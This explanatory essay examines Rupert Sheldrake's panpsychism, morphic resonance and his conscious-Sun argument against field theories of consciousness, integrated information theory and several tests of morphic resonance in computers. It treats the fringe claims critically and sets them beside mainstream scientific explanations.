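# Rupert Sheldrake on electromagnetic fields, panpsychism and conscious machines

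## Sheldrake's view of mind, fields and self-organizing systems

Rupert Sheldrake (born 1942) is a British biologist who earned a doctorate in biochemistry at Cambridge in 1967 and became a fellow of Clare College, where he directed studies in biochemistry and cell biology. With Philip Rubery he worked out how the plant hormone auxin travels from shoot to root. Later research confirmed this work, which is orthodox plant science. In 1981 he published *A New Science of Life*, which proposes that nature has a kind of memory. He later ran experiments on telepathy in dogs and in people guessing who was phoning them.

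Sheldrake holds that some form of mind exists at every level of nature, from atoms to the universe as a whole, and that electromagnetic fields may link minds to bodies. Computers also have electromagnetic fields, so his view raises the question of whether a computer could have a mind. The answer depends on what he means by "mind", "field" and "self-organizing", all of which he uses in his own way.

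### Panpsychism, down to electrons and up to galaxies

Panpsychism is the view that mind or experience is a basic and widespread feature of nature, not confined to brains. Much of its recent appeal comes from dissatisfaction with materialism, the view that physical reality is the only reality. Materialists have to explain why the firing of nerve cells comes with any experience at all, which philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness. In advaya's *Rethinking Consciousness*, a webinar introducing one of his courses, Sheldrake says that a physiologist looking into a brain finds electrical impulses and chemicals such as serotonin, but nothing red or angry. He reports that the philosophers Galen Strawson and Philip Goff respond by supposing that everything, even an electron, has a little consciousness, and that more complex things have more. On this view, human consciousness developed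 from earlier forms of consciousness rather than appearing from nowhere.

Sheldrake applies that argument to systems larger than brains as well as to particles. Closer to Truth's *Sheldrake’s Self-Organizing Systems at All Levels of Complexity*, a summary of his position that he verified in December 2025, describes him as attributing "a kind of mind or consciousness" to atoms, cells, plants and animals, and to the Earth, the Sun, the galaxy and the whole universe. His own paper, *Is the Sun Conscious?* (2021), is more tentative, suggesting only that self-organizing systems at all these levels "might" have experience. He does not expect the larger minds to resemble ours, any more than a dog's does. According to Closer to Truth, he would rather speak of "mind-like aspects" than of consciousness in such cases, because a star's mind might count as unconscious from a human point of view.

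Sheldrake thinks these minds are nested. In BatGap's *Rupert Sheldrake Transcript*, an interview for a series on spirituality, he places the cells of a body within the consciousness of the whole person, the person within that of a society, and so on through the Earth, the solar system and the galaxy. At each level, he argues, the whole is more than the sum of its parts and may have a consciousness of its own. A standard objection to panpsychism, the combination problem, is that it is unclear how the separate experiences of billions of particles in a head could add up to one person's experience. Sheldrake treats the person as a new whole with a mind at its own level, rather than as a sum of smaller minds. But this mostly moves the difficulty, since he still has to explain why some collections of parts make a new whole and others don't.

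Sheldrake appeals to self-organization to separate things that may have minds from things that don't. In his use, a self-organizing system forms and maintains its own pattern, as a crystal, a cell or a flock of birds does. He holds that a table has no mind because people put it together from outside, although the atoms in it may have minds. He excludes machines for the same reason. The distinction has some odd but consistent results. A quartz crystal counts as self-organizing, while a lump of granite containing thousands of quartz crystals is presumably just a heap.

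The blogger Murphy (2026) objects that Sheldrake never properly defines "self-organizing system". He reads the term into Strawson, who has rarely used it, and then explains it by listing examples, with atoms, cells and animals counted as self-organizing and chairs and cars not. The objection is fair, because much of Sheldrake's system depends on the term and its boundary is unclear. A candle flame maintains its own pattern for as long as the wax lasts, and a hurricane does so for a week or two, but we can't tell from a list of clear cases whether either has a mind.

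### Consciousness as choice

In his own theory, Sheldrake defines consciousness by what it does. Closer to Truth quotes him as saying that it is "largely about making choices, considering alternative possibilities." In his view, the physical world could go on in more than one way at any moment, and minds inhabit this range of possible futures, hold several of them together, and select one. Most philosophers who discuss the hard problem instead use "consciousness" to mean the felt quality of experience, such as the redness of red. Sheldrake also starts from that meaning when he criticizes materialism.

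In the advaya webinar, Sheldrake argues that nobody would have free will if physics fixed everything a brain does, or if brain events were blind chance, since a random twitch is not a decision. He therefore proposes that physical law leaves several actions open and that a unified consciousness chooses among them. He adds that brains contain a great deal of randomness, which gives consciousness room to act.

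Sheldrake concludes from the definition that any system in nature whose possibilities are not fixed "would have some measure of consciousness."

Quantum theory does not generally determine what a measurement on an electron will find. It gives a probability for each possible outcome, and one of them happens. The electron therefore has open possibilities, but Sheldrake says that how far it makes "real choices", and how far consciousness occurs in anything so simple, is "arguable and probably undecidable."

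If an electron's choices fell in the proportions that quantum theory predicts, no experiment could distinguish it from an electron that behaves at random. If the choices fell in other proportions, physicists could measure the difference, but they have found none.

Still, the hesitation fits poorly with the principle. If every system with unfixed possibilities has some measure of consciousness, then the electron has some, and the only question is how much. If it really is uncertain whether the electron is conscious, then unfixed possibilities are not enough, and a system also needs whatever turns an open outcome into a chosen one. Sheldrake's remarks on free will fit this weaker reading better, because he treats openness as a precondition of choice and says outright that chance alone does not amount to choice. The weaker claim is also much easier to defend, but getting from quantum physics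 to minds in atoms would then require a separate argument.

A second gap lies between choice and feeling. Someone watching a sunset may experience a good deal while choosing almost nothing. An account of how possibilities get selected also doesn't explain why selecting them should feel like anything, which is the question materialism was supposed to have failed to answer.

Sheldrake does not claim that quantum theory explains consciousness. In the advaya webinar, he calls the leap from particles to minds "a kind of extreme reductionism", since atoms, molecules, cells and networks of nerve cells lie in between and each has to be understood at its own level. He takes from physics only the idea that nature is indeterminate at its base and, he says, at every level above. The claim about higher levels is contestable because quantum randomness tends to average out in large objects, which is why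 billiard balls are so predictable. How much of it remains in the workings of a brain is an open scientific question.

He also attributes a fairly modest amount of consciousness to nature. In the BatGap interview, he points out that most human mental life is habitual and unconscious, and that there is no need to credit molecules and crystals with more consciousness than we have. In his view, atoms and galaxies also act mostly from habit.

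### Morphic fields and morphic resonance

His older and much better-known idea concerns habit. Since the 1920s, some developmental biologists have used the concept of a morphogenetic field, an influence in and around an embryo that shapes its form rather like an invisible mould. Sheldrake encountered the concept while studying plant development at Cambridge. He came to believe that organisms could not inherit such fields through their genes, and in 1973 he thought of another way they could be inherited. He then extended the concept to fields that organize instincts, mental activity and social groups, and called them all morphic fields.

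Sheldrake proposes that memory is inherited through morphic resonance. In Scientific American's *Scientific Heretic Rupert Sheldrake on Morphic Fields, Psychic Dogs and Other Mysteries*, he defined it to the journalist John Horgan as the influence of earlier structures of activity on later, similar ones. The closer the similarity, the stronger the influence, and distance in space or time is no barrier. In his example, a young giraffe tunes in directly to millions of past giraffes, rather than drawing on a memory stored in one place, as a file is stored on a disk. In its most general form, the hypothesis implies that the laws of nature are habits that get stronger with repetition, rather than eternal laws.

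Crystals are the simplest case. When chemists first try to crystallize a new compound, its molecules may be able to pack together in more than one way, and chance partly determines which cluster forms first and when. According to Sheldrake, the chemists may have a long wait because there is no past crystal of this type for the molecules to resonate with. Once a crystal forms, he argues, its pattern makes the same packing slightly more probable in similar solutions everywhere, and each new crystal adds to this influence. The compound should therefore become easier to crystallize all over the world, including in laboratories that have had no contact with the first one.

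In this account, the field changes the probabilities of where molecules go, without overriding the ordinary forces between them. Closer to Truth's *Sheldrake’s Morphic Fields*, another summary that Sheldrake verified, describes morphic fields as "structures of probability" whose organizing activity is itself probabilistic. A morphic field can thus act only where the existing physical forces leave the outcome undetermined.

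Chemists have a more ordinary explanation for compounds that get easier to crystallize. A speck of an existing crystal, carried on dust or clothes, can seed the next batch. A fair test has to keep such specks out and allow for chemists getting better at the procedure.

When Horgan asked for his most powerful evidence, Sheldrake cited experiments on rats rather than crystals. In a series of experiments that began at Harvard in the 1920s, rats learned to escape from a water maze, and later generations learned faster, eventually by a factor of more than ten. Rats in Edinburgh and Melbourne then started roughly where the Harvard rats had left off. In Melbourne the improvement continued, and it also appeared in rats whose ancestors had never been trained. Sheldrake takes that last result as a sign of morphic resonance, because inheritance from trained parents cannot explain it. The result does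 count against inheritance, but it is equally good evidence for anything else that changed for all the rats together, such as their health, their handling or the way the experimenters ran the maze. Sheldrake himself calls the evidence for his hypothesis circumstantial.

### Electromagnetic fields, morphic fields and consciousness

Sheldrake's theory depends on a distinction between electromagnetic and morphic fields that the shared word "field" can obscure. Electromagnetic fields are established physics. Electric charges and currents produce them, instruments measure them, and they surround nerve cells, stars and mobile phones. Morphic fields are Sheldrake's own hypothesis, and no instrument detects them. He proposes that they work by shifting probabilities and carry a memory of earlier systems of the same kind. In his account, only self-organizing systems have them, so a phone has an electromagnetic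 field but no morphic field.

Sheldrake defines consciousness as choosing among possibilities. According to Closer to Truth, he suggests that a self-organizing system's electrical fields may be an interface between its consciousness and its physical structure, but he distinguishes these fields from the consciousness itself.

Sheldrake's wording blurs the distinction between consciousness and morphic fields. He talks of "an integrated field of consciousness" and of the "conscious field" of the Sun, and he counts the fields behind mental activity as morphic. He distinguishes the two most clearly in the BatGap interview, where he attributes habit, which is mostly unconscious, to morphic fields, and creativity and choice to consciousness. If so, habit and choice must both act on the same undetermined events, with habit making the familiar outcome more likely and choice sometimes going against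 it.

### Scientific standing

Scientists widely reject morphic resonance as pseudoscience. The most famous attack is a 1981 editorial in *Nature*, "A book for burning?", in which John Maddox, then the journal's editor, argued that nobody could properly test the hypothesis. Later critics have similarly complained that the idea lacks good evidence and is so vague that almost any result can fit it.

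Sheldrake answers that the hypothesis makes definite predictions, for instance about crystals and rats, and that scientists should test them. He told Horgan that he would like to see a lot more evidence, and that the main question is whether the predicted effects "actually happen."

One joint experiment shows why the dispute has lasted. In 1990 Sheldrake and Steven Rose, a neuroscientist and sharp critic of his, agreed to test whether what earlier batches of day-old chicks had learned would influence later batches. Psi Encyclopedia's *Rupert Sheldrake*, a reference article sympathetic to him, reports that the chicks' avoidance of a yellow light they had learned not to peck increased gradually from batch to batch, although the groups had no contact. Rose declared the hypothesis disconfirmed. The biologist Patrick Bateson, whom Rose asked to analyse the data, thought Sheldrake's interpretation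 misleading. Sheldrake maintained that the results were consistent with his prediction. He and Rose could not agree on a joint paper and published separately. Rose came to doubt that any result would make Sheldrake give up the idea.

Sheldrake's panpsychism and his theory of morphic resonance do not depend on each other. Someone could reject morphic resonance and still believe that stars have minds, or accept that nature has a memory and deny that crystals experience anything.

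## The argument from brains to the Sun

Sheldrake argued for a conscious Sun long before he published the idea in a journal. He put it to Closer to Truth in a 2007 interview. In July 2018 Sheldrake gave a talk on it in Bath, at a conference of the Electric Universe movement, a fringe cosmology in which electricity does much of the work that astronomers assign to gravity. *Is the Sun Conscious?* followed in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in April 2021. Its central argument has four steps:

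1. In people and animals, consciousness goes with patterned electrical activity in the brain.
2. Some theorists hold that the electromagnetic field produced by this activity is itself conscious.
3. The Sun also has patterned electromagnetic activity, on a vastly larger scale.
4. So the Sun might have a mind.

Sheldrake argues by analogy and concludes only that the Sun could have a mind. In 2007 he put the argument to materialists as a question: if consciousness emerges from electrical patterns in brains, "as materialists would assume", why shouldn't the Sun's far more complex patterns come with consciousness too? He rejects materialism, but he can use the premise against materialists without believing it.

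But few materialists hold the premise in that form. Most think brain activity matters for consciousness because of what it does, such as taking in information from the senses, storing memories and guiding a body. A thunderstorm has plenty of electrical activity but does none of these things. Sheldrake therefore needs either a reason to think the Sun's activity does something comparable or a theory on which the right kind of field is enough for consciousness.

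Nobody disputes that the Sun has electromagnetic activity. *Touching the Sun* (Lintott, 2025) describes it as a mass of plasma, gas so hot that electrons have come loose from their atoms, with powerful magnetic fields twisted by the Sun's rotation. Sheldrake suggests that a solar mind might use flares and ejections of plasma to regulate the Sun and the solar system, and might communicate with other stars. He also suggests that the Sun might perceive, and in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Panpsychism* (2022), he proposes that the electromagnetic field filling the heliosphere, the bubble that the solar wind blows around the Sun and planets, could be "its primary sense-organ."

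*Is the Sun Conscious?* seems to have drawn little academic response. PhilArchive lists one work that cites it, a 2024 article by Asier Arias Domínguez in the Spanish philosophy journal *Logos*. The main objections come from science writers and from the theories Sheldrake borrows.

### McFadden's theory of the brain

Sheldrake takes one of those theories from Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist at the University of Surrey. McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory identifies consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field. He offers it as a solution to the binding problem, the question of how a person sees a passing bus as one object when the brain handles its colour, shape and movement in different regions.

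McFadden (2020) argues in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* that neither circuits nor neurons can do this binding on their own. His example is an AND gate, a component that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The output depends on both inputs, but it comes slightly later, when the inputs may already have changed. So the gate combines information over time, and no single physical thing holds all of it at any moment. The same is true of a neuron at the end of a long chain of neurons. In his view, a field differs because its value at each point combines the effects of all the charges around it.

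The theory describes a loop between neurons and the electromagnetic field they produce. When a neuron fires, ions cross its membrane and disturb the surrounding field. The disturbance fades fast, and McFadden estimates that it extends about 80 micrometres, a region containing at most about 200 neurons. When many neurons fire in step, however, their disturbances add up, whereas disturbances from neurons firing out of step tend to cancel. The combined field then acts back on the neurons through voltage-gated ion channels, pores in the membrane that open when the voltage across it changes. A change of less than a millivolt can alter a neuron's firing, and a neuron already close to its threshold may need only one more channel to open before it fires. McFadden proposes that we experience this feedback as conscious thought and will.

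Decent evidence supports parts of the loop. In one experiment that McFadden cites, monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. Slow rhythms in the local field tracked whether the monkeys perceived the target, but the firing of neurons in two early visual areas did not. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025), he also cites work by Pinotsis and Miller on working memory, the brain's short-term store. The neurons that encoded a memory changed from trial to trial, while the electric field stayed stable.

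None of this shows that the field is conscious. Neurons firing in step produce the field, so whatever correlates with their synchronized firing will usually correlate with the field too. The field's stability in the memory experiments is also less surprising than it sounds, because a field sums the activity of many neurons, and sums tend to vary less than their parts.

The account of binding also has a problem, because the electric and magnetic fields at a point amount to six numbers at any instant, and a huge variety of arrangements of charges could produce the same six. McFadden compares the field to a Wi-Fi signal that a phone can pick up anywhere in range, but the phone has to receive the signal for a while to recover a film, which is again integration over time.

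In the best-known experiments against field theories, Karl Lashley and colleagues (1951) and Roger Sperry and colleagues (1955) put conducting material on or in animals' brains to short-circuit the currents that a field theory relies on. The animals' mental performance did not noticeably change. MacIver (2022), in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, replies that the skull resists current, so the strongest fields point inward, towards the centre of the brain, where conductors near the surface would hardly disturb them. He notes that signals recorded from deep electrodes are as large as those at the surface, or larger. The reply is reasonable but still a proposal, and it places the conscious field where it is hardest to measure or disturb.

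Field theories remain a minority position. In *Consciousness*, McFadden concedes that most neurobiologists still locate consciousness in the brain's matter. But field theories are still under consideration, and *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) lists the view that consciousness depends on the electromagnetic field as a current stance.

### From the brain's field to the Sun's

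McFadden does not extend his cemi theory from brains to stars. He says a conscious field must, at minimum, be complex enough to encode complex computations and have the causal power to communicate thoughts to another conscious being. In his view, no field outside a brain meets either condition. He was answering a question about toasters, but his claim as worded also excludes the Sun.

Sheldrake could reply that McFadden is too strict. The Sun does meet one of McFadden's requirements, that a conscious field must act on the matter that produces it. Moving plasma in the Sun generates magnetic fields, and those fields push the plasma around, so the loop is, if anything, tighter than in a brain. But McFadden also requires conscious states to carry information about the outside world, and there is no sign that the Sun's field represents anything. He uses this requirement to explain why people lose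 consciousness in epileptic seizures, when huge numbers of neurons fire in step and produce strong, rhythmic electrical activity with very little content. Most of what anyone has observed in the Sun is also strength and rhythm, which the seizure case suggests are not enough for consciousness.

Sheldrake also relies on the claim that fields are inherently integrative. But McFadden himself says that the universe has a single electromagnetic field, so if being one field made one mind, the universe would have only one mind. McFadden attributes people's separate minds to the rapid fading of each neuron's disturbance of the field and to the networks of synchronized neurons that relay it. He gives the same explanation for split-brain patients, who can seem to have two separate consciousnesses after surgeons cut the bundle of nerves joining the halves of their brains, although both halves are in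 the same field. So the relays unify a mind in his account, and a solar version of the theory would need something in the Sun that does the same.

A broader reading of cemi would suit Sheldrake better. The review *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* calls cemi the leading field theory and takes it to imply that information is conscious at every level, down to elementary particles, "which seems to entail a form of panpsychism." But if every particle has some consciousness, the Sun's particles have it regardless of the Sun's magnetic field. The combination problem also remains, since conscious particles may not add up to a single solar mind.

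### The field as consciousness and the field as interface

McFadden thinks the brain's electromagnetic field is the seat of consciousness and a thought is a pattern in it, whereas Sheldrake thinks the field connects a mind to a body. Sheldrake told *Popular Mechanics* that the Sun's rhythmic fields could be "the interface between the solar mind and the body of the sun," a remark repeated in *Could The Sun Be Conscious?* (Carpineti, 2024). He likewise distinguishes such fields from consciousness itself in the Closer to Truth summary.

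If a certain kind of field is consciousness, then finding that kind of field in the Sun means finding a mind there. But if the field is an interface, finding it shows only that a solar mind, if one existed, would have a way to move plasma.

Sheldrake's abstract makes the difference easy to miss. It reports that on some theories certain fields "actually are conscious", and then says that such theories suggest "a possible physical basis for the solar mind." The first phrase describes other people's view. His own view needs other reasons for thinking the Sun has a mind, mainly that it is a self-organizing system with open possibilities, and that argument could hold without any electromagnetic field.

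Sheldrake also can't simply adopt McFadden's mechanism. McFadden puts the "free" of free will in quotation marks and says that the field's influence on neurons is "entirely causal." Sheldrake needs physical events to be partly undetermined, so that a mind can choose among possible outcomes. The evidence that fields alter how neurons fire fits both views equally well.

### Integrated information

Sheldrake also appeals to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which is not specific to electromagnetism. It measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ. In Sheldrake's summary, human brains have a high Φ and rich experience, systems with a low Φ have only rudimentary experience, and systems with zero Φ have none. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* points out that the theory does not confine experience to living things. Sheldrake thinks the Sun plausibly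 has a high Φ, though he accepts that nobody can calculate it.

The reason lies in the definition of Φ. To find Φ, a theorist lists a system's elements and works out how each possible state of the whole affects the next. The theorist then considers each possible way of cutting the system in two and works out how much of this cause-and-effect structure the cut would destroy. The cut that destroys the least sets the value of Φ. If some cut destroys nothing, Φ is zero, because the supposed system is really two separate ones.

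A system of n elements can be cut in two in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 511 for 10 elements and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. The Sun contains roughly 10⁵⁷ particles. Treating the few million granules of plasma that bubble on its surface as the elements would still leave far too many cuts to check, and nobody knows how each granule would respond to every possible state of the others.

Barrett (2014), in *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics*, notes that existing versions of the theory do not apply to fundamental fields. The standard theory therefore does not define Φ for a solar field, which is a more basic obstacle than the difficulty of computing it. To address this, Barrett hypothesizes that consciousness arises from information intrinsic to fields such as the electromagnetic one. If somebody turned that hypothesis into a usable measure, Sheldrake's claim would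 at least become meaningful for the Sun's field.

We can infer little about the Sun's Φ from its complexity alone. *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) explains that an integrated system can't be divided into nearly independent parts. Millions of granules with little effect on one another would be very complex but hardly integrated. The Sun does have processes that tie it together, including its 11-year magnetic cycle and the pressure waves that make the whole Sun oscillate, so its Φ need not be tiny. But Sheldrake gives no way to tell whether it is high or low.

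He also combines two theories that use "integrated" in different senses. In *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, McFadden says that fields integrate information physically and automatically, just as a person's weight combines the pull of the whole planet. He calls this "very different" from the causal integration that Φ measures. A field that integrates information in McFadden's sense may therefore have a low Φ.

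The theory also fits badly with nested minds. Its exclusion postulate forbids conscious systems from overlapping, so only the one with the highest Φ can be conscious. If the galaxy were conscious, the Sun could not be, and neither could anybody on Earth. Sheldrake wants all of them to be conscious at once. An article that James Blackmon published in the same journal later in 2021 might help him. According to the abstract on ScienceGate's *Journal of Consciousness Studies* page, Blackmon argues that the theory should drop the postulate and allow some conscious systems to overlap. That would permit nested minds, but it would give no reason to believe that the Sun has a mind.

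### How fast a solar mind could think

Sheldrake's paper estimates how long signals would take to travel around a solar mind. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 299,792 kilometres a second. The Sun is about 1,392,000 kilometres across:

1,392,000 ÷ 299,792 ≈ 4.6 seconds

The edge of the heliosphere lies about 120 times as far from the Sun as the Earth does. The Earth's distance is 149.6 million kilometres, so the edge is about 17.95 billion kilometres away:

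17,950,000,000 ÷ 299,792 ≈ 59,900 seconds ≈ 16.6 hours

Solar thought would be slow by human standards, though this does not count against the Sun having a mind. Brain rhythms associated with consciousness often run at around 40 cycles a second, or 25 milliseconds a cycle. If each cycle of a solar thought needed one signal to cross the Sun, it would take about 186 times as long, and the Sun would need about three minutes to do what a brain does in a second. A signal from the edge of the heliosphere would take more than 16 hours to arrive, and a response would take just as long to return. An exchange with the nearest star would take about eight and a half years.

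But these are minimum times, and the real ones are probably much longer. Light can't travel straight through the Sun because the plasma inside scatters and absorbs it almost at once, and its energy takes many thousands of years to escape. Pressure waves do cross the Sun in about two hours, but the granules on the surface last only about ten minutes, so they are replaced several times during one crossing.

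The heliosphere would work even less well as a sense organ. Beyond a point not far from the Sun, the solar wind flows outward faster than magnetic waves can travel through it, so magnetic disturbances among the planets are carried outward and never reach the Sun. Light and radio waves can still get in. But Sheldrake says that the Sun's mind could in principle know about "all events within the solar system" through the heliosphere's magnetic field, which mostly carries information away from the Sun.

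### Stars that steer themselves

Only one part of the paper describes behaviour that a telescope might detect. Sheldrake cites the physicist Greg Matloff, who adopted the novelist Olaf Stapledon's idea that some of a star's motion around its galaxy is voluntary. Matloff (2015), in *Conscious Stars Revisited*, admits that stars have no neurons and looks instead to the simple molecules in the upper layers of cooler stars, including the Sun. In Sheldrake's account, quoted in *Are Stars Conscious*, the stars would steer by firing more jets in one direction than in another. Sheldrake says this need not take much consciousness, perhaps no more than a cell needs to find its place in an embryo.

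The evidence is a pattern called Parenago's Discontinuity. In *Probing Parenago*, Matloff and Tolley (2019) describe it as the finding that cooler, redder stars move faster in the direction of the galaxy's rotation than hotter, bluer ones. The change in speed occurs at about the temperature below which molecules can be detected in starlight. In *Can Panpsychism Become an Observational Science?*, Matloff reports the pattern in more than 6,000 ordinary stars within about 260 light years and in giant stars more than 1,000 light years away. He finds two conventional explanations inadequate: that stars got a push when they left the clouds where they formed, and that the galaxy's spiral arms disturb their orbits.

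Astronomers explain the difference by the stars' ages instead. Hot blue stars burn out quickly, so all the ones we see are young and still move much like the gas they formed from. Cool stars live for billions of years, during which gas clouds and spiral arms repeatedly tug them onto more varied orbits. The break falls where stars' lifetimes become about as long as the age of the galaxy's disc, and molecules play no part in it. Older stars also lag slightly behind the galaxy's rotation on average, which is hard to reconcile with Matloff's claim that the cooler ones are faster.

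Matloff proposed to test his idea with Gaia, a European space telescope that has mapped nearly two billion stars, by checking whether the pattern holds across the galaxy. A galaxy-wide pattern would rule out a purely local cause, but the age explanation also predicts a widespread pattern, because clouds and spiral arms scatter stars everywhere. In the Centauri Dreams dialogue, Alex Tolley also questions whether the available data could falsify the theory.

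The jets are easier to test. Matloff predicts that stars farther from the galaxy's centre will fire more directional jets, and that a young star's jets will point opposite to its path. Carpineti, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, counters that astronomers see jets on many objects but never find stars using them for propulsion. He adds that if Gaia had picked up motions that gravity could not explain, astronomers "would certainly shout about them."

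## Computer hardware and the "resonant computers" proposal

Sheldrake's argument about the Sun might seem to extend to computers, because a chip has highly patterned electrical activity and an electromagnetic field, as the brain and the Sun do. His fullest discussion of hardware is "Resonant computers", a section of an appendix to the 2009 edition of his first book, published in the United States as *Morphic Resonance*. There he instead applies his other theory, morphic resonance, in which past systems influence later similar ones, and considers whether a machine could share in that kind of memory.

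### Why Sheldrake excludes ordinary machines

In *Morphic Resonance*, Sheldrake gives two reasons for excluding machines from his theory. People assemble them in factories from components, so they are not self-organizing. Their working is also "strictly determinate", because designers want them to be predictable and to do the same things repeatedly. A morphic field is supposed to impose pattern on events that physics leaves undetermined, so it could not affect a machine that has no such events.

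Computers do use random numbers, in games and simulations for instance, but Sheldrake points out that these are generally pseudorandom. A toy generator shows what he means. Take a number, multiply it by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16:

next number = (5 × current number + 3) mod 16

Starting from 7, the rule gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, through all sixteen values before repeating. Everyone who starts from 7 gets the same list, even though it looks random. Real generators use far larger numbers but are just as deterministic.

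This answer was stronger in 2009 than it is now. Since 2012, Intel's mainstream processors have included circuits that draw random bits from electrical noise, so programs do not determine everything that happens in an ordinary laptop. Even without such a circuit, heat jostles the electrons in every transistor. Designers leave a wide gap between the voltages that count as 0 and as 1, so the jostling almost never changes a result. Engineers work to make computers deterministic, and they can choose not to.

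Randomness alone would not satisfy Sheldrake. A Geiger counter clicks at moments that quantum theory does not determine, but it is still a factory-made device. Containing something self-organizing is not enough either. A chip is a slice of a single silicon crystal, which has a morphic field in Sheldrake's scheme, but that field would concern how silicon atoms pack together, not what the program does.

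### Varela's 100 million repetitions

Francisco Varela (1946–2001), a Chilean neuroscientist, tried to test morphic resonance in a computer in the 1980s. He had thought hard about self-organization. *Francisco J. Varela*, a website about his career, quotes him describing the brain as a process "with a rich self-organizing capacity" rather than as machinery for handling representations.

According to Sheldrake, Varela programmed a computer to carry out the same sequence of operations 100 million times and measured how long the repetitions took. Varela reasoned that if a compound crystallizes more readily the more often it has done so before, and if the changes a running program makes in a silicon chip are equivalent to repeated crystallizations, then those changes should also get faster. He found no such speed-up. Varela and J. Letelier published the result in the spring 1988 issue of the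 *Skeptical Inquirer*, a magazine critical of paranormal claims, and Varela claimed that it falsified Sheldrake's hypothesis.

Sheldrake replied in the same magazine the following winter. He said that a crystal forms spontaneously, whereas a computer imposes changes on its chip, so the two differ in kind. He put more weight on the technical objection that the computer's clock determined its speed, which many of the magazine's readers had also noticed.

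A clock in this sense is a circuit that sends out regular ticks, and the chip moves through its instructions in time with them. Varela's computer ticked once every microsecond, so:

run time = number of ticks × 1 microsecond

Suppose, for illustration, that his sequence took ten ticks. A hundred million repetitions would then take a billion ticks, or 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). Suppose also that morphic resonance is real and cuts the time the transistors need to settle after each tick from 200 nanoseconds at the start of the run to 100 by the end. They would then wait 900 nanoseconds for the next tick instead of 800, and the run would still take 1,000 seconds.

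Sheldrake was right. Varela would have measured the same time whether or not morphic resonance exists, so the test gave no evidence for either side.

Novelty was also a problem, because by 1988 transistors had already switched an enormous number of times in millions of machines. Any habit of switching would have been well established, and another 100 million runs on one computer would hardly have strengthened it.

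An engineer could fix the timing, however, with a ring oscillator. This is a loop made of an odd number of inverters, components that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The loop can never settle, so it flips back and forth as fast as its transistors allow, without a clock. With 101 inverters that each take 50 picoseconds, a full cycle lasts 2 × 101 × 50 picoseconds, or 10.1 nanoseconds, which gives about 99 million cycles a second. If the transistors got 1% faster, the loop would complete about a million more cycles a second, which a cheap instrument could detect. Chip makers already use such rings to monitor their transistors, and the rings tend to slow slightly over long use as the transistors wear.

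Sheldrake could not attribute that result to the clock. He would have to rely on his other reply, that switching in a chip is unlike the growth of a crystal. This is reasonable, since a voltage drives the electrons through the transistor and leaves little room for their pattern to vary. But it saves the hypothesis only by excluding chips from it, and the repaired test would then provide no evidence about crystals or rats.

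### A hoax and a real experiment

Sheldrake recalls that one morning in the spring of 1990, science journalists and university computing departments began telephoning him about an article in the British magazine *Computer Shopper*, which turned out to be an April Fool's hoax. The article described an Italian computer scientist, Lora Pfilo, who had repeatedly run the same program on a machine with 256,000 processors. The first run took 40 minutes, the next two took 23 and 13, and the time eventually fell to 1 minute 12 seconds. The article also said that a Professor Kvitlen Duren from Kiev had seen the same effect in a computer with a source of quantum randomness, but not in one that used pseudorandom numbers. When Sheldrake rang the magazine, the author asked him to look at the date on the issue, which was 1 April. "Lora Pfilo" is an anagram of "April fool", and the professor in the photograph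 was the author's colleague in a false beard.

The hoaxers, Adrian Owen and John Kozak, had designed a better experiment than Varela's. Their imaginary program was a genetic algorithm, which makes a batch of candidate solutions, keeps the best, alters and recombines them at random, and repeats this over many generations. The clock still fixes the length of each step, but the number of generations depends partly on which random changes occur. A morphic field that favoured useful changes could therefore shorten the run. The two computers in Kiev also made a sensible comparison, since only one had undetermined events for a field to influence.

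In 1993 Steven Rooke, a programmer in Tucson, Arizona, tried something similar in earnest. He used a Zener diode as his source of randomness. This component lets current flow backwards above a certain voltage, and a circuit can amplify the irregularities in that current and turn them into random numbers. Rooke fed these numbers to a genetic algorithm that evolved pictures towards a target image, and he looked for faster convergence over a randomized series of runs. He overcame various technical problems, but the results were inconclusive. The program produced beautiful images, which he later sold.

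Sheldrake doesn't report the number of runs or the convergence rates, so readers can't tell whether there was no trend or Rooke did too few runs to detect one.

Looking back on the experiment in October 2007, Rooke doubted that the noise source and the program had been coupled tightly enough to form a morphic field. Sheldrake argues that all the parts of a system are linked in a morphic field, but in Rooke's set-up the numbers went into the computer and nothing came back. The diode would have produced the same kind of noise if the program had been sorting addresses. For closer coupling, he says, the program and the random number generator would have to affect each other.

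This fits Sheldrake's idea of a self-organizing whole. But Rooke raised the doubt fourteen years after an experiment failed to find the effect, and neither he nor Sheldrake says how much coupling would have been enough.

### Feedback and analog robots

The mathematician Ralph Abraham suggested to Sheldrake that pointing a video camera at a screen showing the camera's own output would be a simple way to close the loop. Each picture grows out of the one before it, and small irregularities can fade or build up into moving patterns. Abraham would run the screen at low definition to leave room for random noise. Light also reaches the camera as separate particles that arrive irregularly, and the size of this irregularity depends on the picture's brightness. The picture therefore affects the noise, which affects the next picture, giving the two-way link that Rooke's computer lacked.

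Sheldrake says that analog computers, which work with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, were serious rivals to digital machines in the 1950s, and that their oscillating circuits could develop complex, self-organizing patterns. He cites William Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby showed how such circuits could model brain activity, including sudden jumps between states. His best-known machine, the homeostat, had four linked units, each of which changed its own wiring when its reading went out of bounds, until the whole machine became stable.

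The claim that machines cannot be self-organizing would have surprised engineers in the 1960s. In *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements*, Asaro describes a large array of analog machines that the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois built in that decade. These machines helped shape a research movement named after self-organizing systems. Asaro complains that histories of artificial intelligence have largely overlooked the machines because the histories concentrate on digital computers.

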